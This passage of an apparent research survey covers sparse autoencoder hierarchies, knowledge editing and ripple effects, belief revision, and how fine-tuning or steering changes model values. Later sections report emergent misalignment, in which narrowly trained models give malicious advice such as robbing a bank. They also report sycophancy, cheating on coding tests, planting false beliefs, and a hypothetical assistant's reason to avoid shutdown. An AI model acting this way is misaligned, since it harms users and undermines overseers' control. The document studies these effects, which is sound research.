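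On a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, the model scored 0.80 at detecting ingredients and 0.79 at detecting their varieties, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out discovered concepts that did not match a known one with a score above 0.7, so they overstate how many discovered concepts are meaningful. Correcting discovered concepts often improved the model's final answer, but correcting some had no effect or made the answer worse.

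### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with nested reconstruction and allows more than two levels. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each one a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or the root of the tree. A latent whose parent is another latent can be active only if that parent is. The loss requires the first layer to reconstruct the input alone, the first two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

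The method adjusts the tree during training because a badly chosen parent may rarely be active, which leaves its children inactive and unable to learn. Every few thousand steps, it moves latents that have been inactive for a long time to parents that are often active or whose inputs the autoencoder still reconstructs poorly.

Cao and colleagues also argue that a gate alone does not make two latents parent and child in meaning. One of their latents responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and another responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those political words, so the usual test, which checks whether the parent is active whenever the child is, wrongly classed the political latent as a child of the time latent.

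They add a second test, in which both latents must help rebuild the child's concept. They train a probe to find the direction for that concept and check whether both latents' directions are among the five most similar to it. In the Europe example, the full French concept is (**e** + **f**)/√2. Both **e** and **f** have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so both contribute. The time latent contributes little to the concept of a political party, so it fails the test.

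Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents. One of them, *matching pursuit*, selects latents in sequence, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not.

| Design | Splitting and absorption | Reconstruction | Valid parent–child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Worse than Matryoshka and Tree SAE | Worse than Tree SAE | Fewer than Tree SAE |
| Matryoshka | Among the best | Worse than Tree SAE | Fewer than Tree SAE |
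| Tree SAE | Among the best | Second best | Most |
| Matching pursuit | Worst | Best | Fewer than Tree SAE |

The matching pursuit results show that better reconstruction does not imply less absorption. Tree SAE did well on both, without the reconstruction trade-off that Bussmann and colleagues reported for Matryoshka autoencoders.

Its main drawback is that many latents are never active. In one test, moving these latents to new parents reduced their share to almost zero, but that run also used an extra loss term in every layer to revive them. In the main comparison, Cao and colleagues used this term only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents unused. Some pairs in the learned tree still fail the test of meaning.

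### Do the learned hierarchies make sense?

Grandien and colleagues compared six designs by the hierarchies they produce. H-SAE specifies its own hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked two latents if one was nearly always active when the other was. In a fully absorbed pair, the parent is inactive when the child is active, so this method cannot link them, and absorption appears as missing links.

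The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Of the two kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder, the one described above nests dictionaries of different sizes, and the other rebuilds each input from different numbers of active latents. EWG-SAE sorts latents into groups that are not nested.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
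|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

H-SAE has the most latents in its hierarchy because its design puts all of them there. Grandien and colleagues checked whether its child latents were more specific than their parents by measuring how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another. By this measure, almost none of the children were more specific, and many latents had no clear meaning. The soft form of absorption also remained, since parent and child activations were poorly correlated.

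This seems to contradict the sensible examples that Muchane and colleagues found, but they used text and a language model. Similarity between images is only a rough measure of how general a concept is. Still, the result shows that a gate can force a parent to be active with its child without making the parent a more general concept.

The Matryoshka autoencoder with nested dictionaries reduced hard absorption, but most of its latents were broad, with no clear difference in generality between parents and children. The version with nested sparsity gave the best hierarchies. It grouped birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also grouped angels with birds, presumably because of their wings, and swimming pools with billiard tables under one "pool" latent. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so the shared English word probably caused the second grouping.

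Both Matryoshka versions remained susceptible to soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing this may require a looser sparsity constraint, because an autoencoder with more active latents and a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without that hierarchy.

### A defect of the tool or of the flat list?

Absorption may be a defect of the autoencoder. On this view, the network represents Europe in French inputs and uses that representation, but the pressure for sparsity hides it. If this is right, the part of the "France" latent that affects the network's output about the continent should be its European component, autoencoders trained on the same network should absorb different cases, and a better objective should restore the general latent even if the dictionary remains a flat list.

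The evidence on first letters supports the first two. Removing the S direction from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the answer, and the set of absorbed letters varied widely between autoencoders for the same model. Matryoshka training supports the third, because it reduces absorption without adding links between latents.

Alternatively, absorption may occur because a flat list of independent features is the wrong format for nested concepts. If so, it should persist across dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and ways of enforcing sparsity, as Chanin and colleagues found. Adding a hierarchy should also both reduce absorption and improve reconstruction, because it would fit the activations better. Tree SAE did both on GPT-2 small, and H-SAE improved reconstruction on Gemma. But H-SAE learned poor hierarchies on images, so a hierarchical format doesn't guarantee that the dictionary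 learns the right concepts.

For hard absorption, the objective seems to matter more than the format, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which use a flat list, do about as well as Tree SAE. The flat format may explain why this comes with worse reconstruction. Changing the objective or the format hasn't solved soft absorption. Someone who only needs to monitor one known attribute can avoid the problem by training a probe on labelled examples. Martin-Linares and Ling note that such probes often work as well as an autoencoder's latents or better.

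For country and continent, it is also possible that the network has no separate representation of Europe, in which case a dictionary with only country latents would be accurate. The experiment on "short" suggests that a researcher could test this by removing the European component from the "France" latent and asking the model about both attributes. If only the answer about the continent changes, the network uses a separate direction for Europe, and the autoencoder has absorbed it into the "France" latent. If both answers change, "Europe" may be only a summary of the countries.

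## Should changing one fact change the facts it implies?

An interchange intervention lasts for one prompt. To make a model treat Lyon as a Japanese city from now on, researchers have to change its weights, which they call *fact editing* or *knowledge editing*. They often describe the result as a change in what the model believes. Here, as in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), "believes" means only that the model behaves as if the fact were true.

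### How fact editing works

Most methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Lyon, country, France) and try to replace the object. The plainest method is fine-tuning, which means a little more training on the new fact. *ROME*, a well-known alternative, changes a single layer. Its designers looked for the layers that matter most for recalling facts, and treated part of one such layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key **k** is the pattern that the subject produces, and the value *W***k** is what the memory adds to the activation. In its simplest form, with **k** of length 1, the edit is

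*W*(new) = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ,

where **v** is a value that leads the model to answer "Japan". The memory now returns **v** for **k**. For another key **k**′, the output shifts by (**k**·**k**′)(**v** − *W***k**). This is nothing if the keys are at right angles, and 80% of the full shift if their dot product is 0.8. ROME's full formula also protects common keys, and its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers to install many facts at once.

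A language model reads from left to right, so the key at "Lyon" is the same in "Lyon is in the country of" and "Lyon is in the continent of". The edit therefore changes what both prompts retrieve. The answer about the continent could become "Asia", stay "Europe" or turn into "Japan", depending on how later layers use the new value. If **v** contained the vector for Asia, as the nested account suggests it might, "Asia" would be likely. But ROME searches for a **v** that produces "Japan", and that vector need not contain the vector for Asia.

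According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally checked whether an edit works on the original prompt, carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated prompts alone. Later benchmarks also require the facts that the edit implies to change. An edit that changed only Lyon's country, from France to Japan, could pass all three traditional checks, yet the model would then place Lyon in both Japan and Europe. Strict disentanglement, applied to facts, would produce this result because it keeps every other fact fixed, including Lyon's continent, which depends on its country, as well as unrelated facts such as the population of Poland.

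### What belief revision theory requires

Philosophers and logicians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the most influential theory, AGM, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, which contains everything that follows from its members. Someone who believes "Lyon is in France" and "every place in France is in Europe" therefore believes "Lyon is in Europe".

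*Revision* adds a new belief. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains the main postulates:

- The result is again a belief set, and it contains the new belief.
- If the new belief is consistent with the old ones, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from the combination.
- The agent can accept any consistent belief, and its wording makes no difference.

If the new belief contradicts old ones, the agent has to give up some of the old ones. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes minimal change as one of the theory's central ideas, meaning that the agent should give up as little as possible.

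In the four-country world, no place is in two countries or on two continents, so revising by "Lyon is in Japan" removes "Lyon is in France". If the agent keeps the rule that places in Japan are in Asia, the new set must contain "Lyon is in Asia" and cannot contain "Lyon is in Europe". Strict isolation, which changes Lyon's country to Japan but leaves its continent as Europe, then produces an inconsistent set.

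*Contraction* removes a belief without adding another. To give up "Lyon is in Europe", an agent must also drop "Lyon is in France" or "every place in France is in Europe", because together they imply it. Dropping either one is enough, and logic does not determine which. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* points out that AGM starts with no belief stronger than any other, and that it offers postulates that any reasonable method should satisfy rather than a single method.

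Most people would drop the belief about Lyon's country and keep a rule that also covers Paris and Marseille. But the same choice arises for Cayenne, where the belief about the country is right and the rule is wrong. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know the geography. Later versions of the theory rank beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them, which determines what to drop, but someone has to supply the ranking first.

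An agent that moves Lyon to Asia first gives up whatever beliefs rule out "Lyon is in Asia", a step called contraction, and then adds that statement. If it gives up its belief about Lyon's country but keeps the rules linking countries to continents, its new belief set contains "Lyon is in Japan or China" but neither "Lyon is in Japan" nor "Lyon is in China". This is a valid belief set, but a language model that has to name Lyon's country must give each name a probability.

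### When the right outcome is undefined

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that the correct outcome of an edit is often unclear. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and nobody knows what probability the model should give each option. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, several new addresses are possible and none is clearly the most likely. Bayesian theories, which work with degrees of belief, need background probabilities to handle these cases, and researchers rarely check which ones a model has.

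Edits also lack context. Hase and colleagues give the example "The Space Needle is in London", which comes with no source, evidence or conversation. Even when an edit names a country, what it implies depends on this missing context. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* distinguishes correcting beliefs about a fixed world from keeping up with a world that changes, and the two call for different postulates. If "Lyon is in Japan" corrects a mistake about where Lyon lies, then Lyon is in Asia, and the latitude and language previously attributed to it are probably wrong too. If it reports that France has ceded Lyon to Japan, the city has not moved and is still in Europe. Lyon is then an exception to the rule that Japanese cities are in Asia, just as Cayenne, in South America, is an exception to the rule that French cities are in Europe.

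*EVEDIT* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by pairing each edit with a *deduction anchor*, the existing knowledge that stays fixed. It erases whatever conflicts with what the anchor and the edit together imply. The anchor would include "places in Japan are in Asia" for the correction and "Lyon is in Europe" for the cession.

It can also be hard to tell why an edit failed. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes: the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating many authors with different beliefs instead of having its own.

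To test edits against known answers, researchers generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an artificial world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a small language model on the corpus from scratch and used a Bayesian model to calculate the probabilities it should assign after each edit. Fine-tuning taught the model the edited fact every time and barely changed its answers about other people. But when a second fact about the same person should have changed, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Larger models may do better, since this one had 83 million parameters and had not learned what "not" means. The links between facts were also only probable, whereas a country determines its continent.

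### RippleEdits, MQuAKE and TAXI

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *ripple effect* for the further changes that an edit requires. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests. The table shows them for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
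| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

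Logical generalisation also covers places, because a city is in the same part of the world as its country. Cohen and colleagues listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, which other relations depend on it. The last test therefore penalises changes only to facts that should stay the same, whereas *RAVEL*'s Iso score penalises changes to any other attribute.

The researchers edited facts that had recently entered Wikidata, random facts, and facts about popular subjects. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The next table shows average accuracy on GPT-2 in percent. MEND, the third method, trains a second network to turn gradients into edits.

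| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The edits failed to change most implied facts correctly, and they also changed over 60% of the answers about the same subject that should have stayed the same. The shared key at the subject's name may explain part of this damage. Popular subjects were especially hard to edit. With ROME on the model GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

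Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA 7B.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. Its questions join two to four facts, as in "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", and an edit to any link should change the final answer. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall all the separate facts for 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the questions. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 19.9%. Before editing, it could recall every fact but still answered only 40.5% of the questions, so some of the failure comes from a general weakness at joining facts. Zhong and colleagues did much better with a method that keeps edits in a list outside the model. The model splits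 each question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the list.

In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) come closest to testing the relation between dogs and mammals. They move a subject to a new category and ask multiple-choice questions about its properties. If a Labrador becomes a cat, it should stop barking but remain a mammal. *TAXI* scores the properties that should change separately from those that should stay the same, much as a fair test of country edits would separate moves between continents from moves within one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 2 7B and for people who imagined the same changes.

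| | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning | 23 | 73 |
| ROME | 43 | 76 |
| New category stated in the prompt | 47 | 91 |
| People | 86 | 91 |

Fine-tuning did no better than guessing on the properties that should change. ROME did better than guessing, even though the edit didn't mention any of the properties, so changing the category also changed some of the properties it implies. People were about twice as accurate, which suggests that the right outcome is usually clear for everyday categories.

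### Better edits, little more spread

These experiments used models that are now old, but newer weight editors have a similar weakness. *SUIT* (2025) compared three of them on 100 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects. Logical generalisation was 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for SUIT. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% on preservation, while MEMIT scored 7%. Recent methods have thus improved far more at leaving other facts unchanged than at updating implied ones.

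*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows the same separation in models that fill in text in any order. Correcting the editing method made many more edits succeed, but on the facts that both the original and corrected methods edited successfully, logical generalisation stayed at 33% for one model and 50% for the other.

The scores can also overstate how well an editor spreads changes to related facts. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains an editor specifically for this purpose, warns that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions correctly by copying from the edit. In the tests for aliases and for Compositionality II, the answer is the new object. A question about Lyon's continent avoids this problem, since an edit that places Lyon in Japan doesn't mention Asia.

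*ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to guide how an edit spreads to related facts. This resembles keeping separate variables and joining them with a rule, and the rules would need the same exceptions for places such as Cayenne.

### Documents and prompts

Training on documents has produced the most convincing changes in the facts that an edited fact implies. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, another model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar texts that assume the new fact is true, and the edited model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web text, and compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts.

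One of the 24 false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The test tasks, which never mentioned this fact, included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models given the fact in their prompt both used the false temperature in their answers, while AlphaEdit's edits generalised poorly. In a debate with another model, the prompted models often gave up the fact, while the document-trained ones usually defended it. Training on documents worked less well for false facts that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

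A good answer about bakery safety may not show that the change spread, because the answer may repeat something from the training documents instead of following from the temperature. The documents were based on a detailed description of a world where the fact holds, which included some of its implications. That description does help with the missing context, because it can specify which consequences follow.

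Sutradhar and Roger's experiment partly removes this doubt. They trained a model based on Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a tag before its documents. Then they put a new fact in the tag, without training the model on any documents about it. On simple questions, the model acted on such facts without mentioning the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model did so 9% of the time, partly because an answer counted as a failure if it named the prompt as its source. On causal implications and numerical estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the fact in question, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. So a model can work out some consequences that no training document stated. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and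 the model abandoned them more readily when challenged.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared giving models information in a prompt with fine-tuning them on the same information. Models often generalised more flexibly from the prompt, while fine-tuned models could fail on reversed relations and simple deductions. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the prompt.

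The difference probably arises because a model with "Lyon is in Japan" in its prompt can look up Japan's continent as it answers. After a weight edit, the same lookup finds Japan's continent only if the edit changes the country before the lookup happens.

### Entailment or association?

Editing one fact might change another because the first implies the second, or because the network stores the two in similar ways. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* Their measure, *GradSim*, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient, **φ**, describes how the probability of its answer changes with each of the network's weights, so a small change Δ**θ** to the weights alters that probability by about **φ**·Δ**θ**. If two facts have similar gradients, a change that raises the probability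 of one will usually raise the probability of the other.

When ROME and MEMIT were used to edit facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, success on implied facts correlated with GradSim, a measure of how similar two facts' gradients are, at up to 0.85. GradSim showed no significant correlation with success on facts that should have stayed the same. The first result could still be consistent with edits following entailment, if implied facts also tend to have similar gradients. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where one fact implies another but their gradients differ, or where the gradients are similar but neither fact implies the other.

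An edit can also spread to statements it should not change. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues link failures to update related facts to low similarity between the gradients of the edited and related facts, but in this case the similarity was high. The models also answered "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for that answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic", the answer the edit implies.

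Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, found that newer models have the same problem with negation. For an update to respect logic automatically, the gradients of a fact and its negation should point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. In Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, the cosine was about 0.85, so a small update that makes a statement more probable will often make its negation more probable too.

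They also proved a limit on how changes spread to implied facts. "Lyon is in Asia" follows from "Lyon is in Japan *and* Japan is in Asia", so a change to one fact can spread automatically to the facts it implies only if gradients can handle "and". Suppose a function *F*, linear in each of its two inputs, gives the gradient of "*p* and *q*" from the gradients of *p* and *q*.

1. Let **u** be the gradient of *p*. Since "*p* and *p*" means *p*, *F*(**u**, **u**) = **u**.
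2. Negation reverses the gradient, and "not *p* and not *p*" means "not *p*", so *F*(−**u**, −**u**) = −**u**.
3. Because *F* is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel, so *F*(−**u**, −**u**) = *F*(**u**, **u**) = **u**.

Hence **u** = −**u**, which is possible only if **u** is zero, and then no small update could change *p*. The theorem's condition is strict because it requires changes to spread correctly under every possible small update. The result means we can't rely on the geometry of small updates to extend a change from Japan to Asia, but Chang and colleagues note that carefully chosen directions, or longer training that changes the gradients, could still succeed.

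Similarity also predicts changes between facts with no logical connection. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of two facts at one middle layer before any edit. They then applied five editing methods to three models and measured how much the model's output on the second fact changed. The rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, well above GradSim's. In their example, an edit about politics changes an answer about music. They did not measure whether the changes were correct, so their result is evidence only about association.

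After fine-tuning on new facts, a model may draw sensible inferences from them, but it may also hallucinate. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) traces both to the model's ability to connect separate pieces of knowledge. For example, a model that learns that Alice lives in Paris may sensibly guess that she speaks French.

The evidence from direct edits to weights suggests that changes spread by association rather than entailment. Editing a fact strengthens the facts it entails when they are stored similarly, but it also strengthens negations and irrelevant facts that are stored similarly. Experiments with documents and prompts give more support to entailment, but they mix strict consequences with merely plausible ones.

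Similarity cannot track entailment exactly, because it is symmetric. The similarity between Lyon's country and Lyon's continent is the same whichever one a researcher edits and whatever the new value is. But as the four-country world showed, what else should change depends on both the attribute edited and its new value. A researcher could test whether edits spread by association alone by changing Lyon's country to Germany in one copy of a model and to Japan in another, then asking both copies for the continent. If so, "Europe" should lose about the same amount of probability in both copies.

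## Changing values and goals that entail one another

Developers try to change what language models value as well as what they state as fact, for example to make a model more honest or to stop it flattering its users. Here, saying that a model has a value or goal means only that its behaviour fits that value or goal. Directly editing a fact in a model seems to affect similar statements more than statements that logically follow from it, and changing a value could go wrong in the same way. Values also depend on one another in more ways than countries and continents do.

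### Three kinds of link

A general rule *entails* its specific cases. If a shop's chatbot never deceives customers, it never deceives them about prices. A developer who adds the general rule therefore also adds honesty about prices, and a chatbot that starts lying about prices no longer follows the general rule. But a chatbot can be honest about prices and still lie about delivery dates, and one that drops the general rule may stay honest about prices.

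A *means-end* link depends on a belief. An assistant that has the goal of finishing a report, and believes that a shutdown would prevent this, has a reason to avoid shutdown. The reason disappears if the assistant learns that a colleague can finish the report, although its goal stays the same. It also disappears if the assistant gives up the goal, unless another goal requires it to keep running. Removing only the subgoal of avoiding shutdown is less stable, because the assistant can derive it again from the goal and the belief.

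*Association* comes from the text a model learns from, where some traits tend to occur together. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes models fine-tuned on bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The models began to act in many ways as if it were the 19th century. This shift makes sense as a prediction, because the names are evidence about what sort of text the model is continuing, but using an old bird name doesn't entail the other behaviors and isn't a means to them. If two traits are only associated, a developer can reasonably want to change one and keep the other.

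### One rule and three cases

Suppose the chatbot has a switch for "never deceive customers" and three more for never deceiving them about prices, delivery dates and refunds. Four switches have 2⁴ = 16 settings. If the general rule is on, all three cases must be on, which allows one setting. If it is off, the cases can take any of their 2³ = 8 settings. Nine settings are therefore consistent, but if the switches are independent, the seven inconsistent ones are also possible. With *n* cases, 2ⁿ + 1 of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ settings are consistent, so ten cases give 1,023 inconsistent settings out of 2,048.

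The setting with all three cases on and the general rule off is consistent only because the chatbot could still lie about another subject. If the three cases covered every subject, the general rule would be on exactly when all three were, and only eight settings would be consistent.

Ten of the 36 ways to flip one switch from a consistent setting produce an inconsistency. Seven turn on the general rule while at least one case is off, and three turn off a case while the general rule is on.

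A country always determines its continent, but the general rule determines the specific ones only when it is on. The direction of entailment is also reversed. Being French entails being European, so the specific attribute entails the general one, whereas here the general rule entails the specific ones. Chatbots that never deceive anyone are a subset of those that never deceive anyone about prices. In a nested representation, the vector for the general rule would therefore contain the vectors for the specific rules. With one coordinate each for prices, delivery dates, refunds and everything else, honesty about prices might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and general honesty (1, 1, 1, 1). General honesty then has several parents, so it fits Xiong's overlapping regions better than a tree.

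If separate variables are joined by a rule, each case could follow the assignment

Case := General rule OR Separate reason,

where a separate reason for honesty about prices might be a law on price labels. The three positions then recommend different edits.

| Edit | Strict disentanglement | Nesting | Separate variables joined by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the general rule when all four are off | Turns on only the general rule, which is inconsistent | Turns on all four | Turns on all four |
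| Remove the general rule when all four are on | Leaves the three cases on | Turns off all four if the developer subtracts the whole vector, or only the general rule if the developer subtracts the last coordinate | Leaves on only the cases that have a separate reason |
| Remove the rule about prices when all four are on | Leaves the general rule on, which is inconsistent | Takes prices out of the general vector, so the general rule no longer holds | Requires turning off the general rule too |

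All three give a logically consistent result when the developer removes the general rule, but they differ in which cases they keep. So the developer has to decide whether to keep the cases without the rule.

Applying the three positions to values is an analogy that has not been tested directly. *RAVEL* swaps a country inside a network and checks the effect on the continent, but none of the following experiments does the same with a general rule and each of its cases. Most train or steer a model and observe its behaviour.

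### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers to 6,000 questions and tested it on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. When a user needed cash quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

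Entailment explains little of this. A model that gives dangerous advice about cars no longer follows a rule against ever giving dangerous advice, so the general rule must be off. But in the chatbot example, the other two cases can stay on when one is turned off. Likewise, nothing in the training data required GPT-4o to give up its other good behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to look for the cause. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and several others were active on sarcasm or satire. Adding the strongest latent's direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment. This latent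 was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's answers showed no misalignment at that level.

They propose that a model learns many personas, including bad ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a bad persona lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more probable. It also strengthens the persona's other traits, so on this account the change spreads by association. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

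Another possible explanation is that the model acquires the goal of harming people and gives bad advice as a means to it. However, steering GPT-4o with the strongest latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while a latent for satire could produce those errors. It is not obvious why a single harmful goal would increase one behaviour without the other.

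Wang and colleagues could also reverse the change easily. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of good answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. Retraining on health thus improved the model's behaviour on other subjects, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed trained models to give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally, by penalising changes to their output in other domains. This setting is consistent in the same sense as in the chatbot example, since the general rule and one case are off while the other cases are on. But according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the general solution is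 more stable and efficient than the narrow one, which would explain why models need the penalty to learn the narrow one.

### How far the change spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared the sizes of the narrow and broad effects. They fine-tuned five models on either unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers in one domain and measured how often the models gave such answers in other domains. They converted each rate to a *probit* score, the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes 1.

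For each pair of domains, the models' scores fell close to a single line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so the behaviour spread less only if the model also learned less of it in the training domain. Restricting training to the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe answers. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If 10% of the do-it-yourself answers were unsafe when half of the medical answers were, a rise to 84% in medical advice would go with a rise in do-it-yourself advice to about 26% at the first slope and 18% at the second.

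Sycophancy spread almost completely from law to other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. Entailment does not require this either, since a model can flatter people about legal problems without flattering them about medical ones. But both behaviors are instances of a general tendency to flatter, which the models seem to have learned.

Where a trained behaviour appears also depends on the instructions used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. Each version learned its behaviour under one of 15 *system prompts*, instructions that come before the conversation. A behaviour stayed more confined to its training prompt when the model's activations under that prompt were further from its activations under the default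 prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues infer that a shared default persona influences more specific ones. This resembles nesting, but influence is a looser relation than the containment in Park and colleagues' theory. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training help predict which answers will become misaligned afterwards. Both results are consistent with association, because similarities that existed before training partly determine where the change spreads.

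### Persona vectors and their side effects

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a model's character trait without training, by adding a direction called a *persona vector* to its activations or subtracting it from them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers calculate this vector by subtracting the average activation without the trait from the average activation with the trait.

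Vectors for different traits often overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, and the effect on carelessness was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes such overlap as undesirable. In its example from word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "nurse", which changes the profession when only the gender was meant to change. But the paper also says some overlap may be inherent in the traits, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment.

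*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made the directions for five personality traits strictly perpendicular, which reduced their dependence but made steering much less effective. The paper suggests that the traits share content the model needs for coherent answers. Similarly, in the four-country world, removing the continent from a country's vector also removed part of what identified the country. The comparison is only an analogy, because none of the five personality traits determines another.

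Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects among 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered about 50 of the behaviours, each at five strengths, and had another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and brief answers, explained about 64% of the variation.

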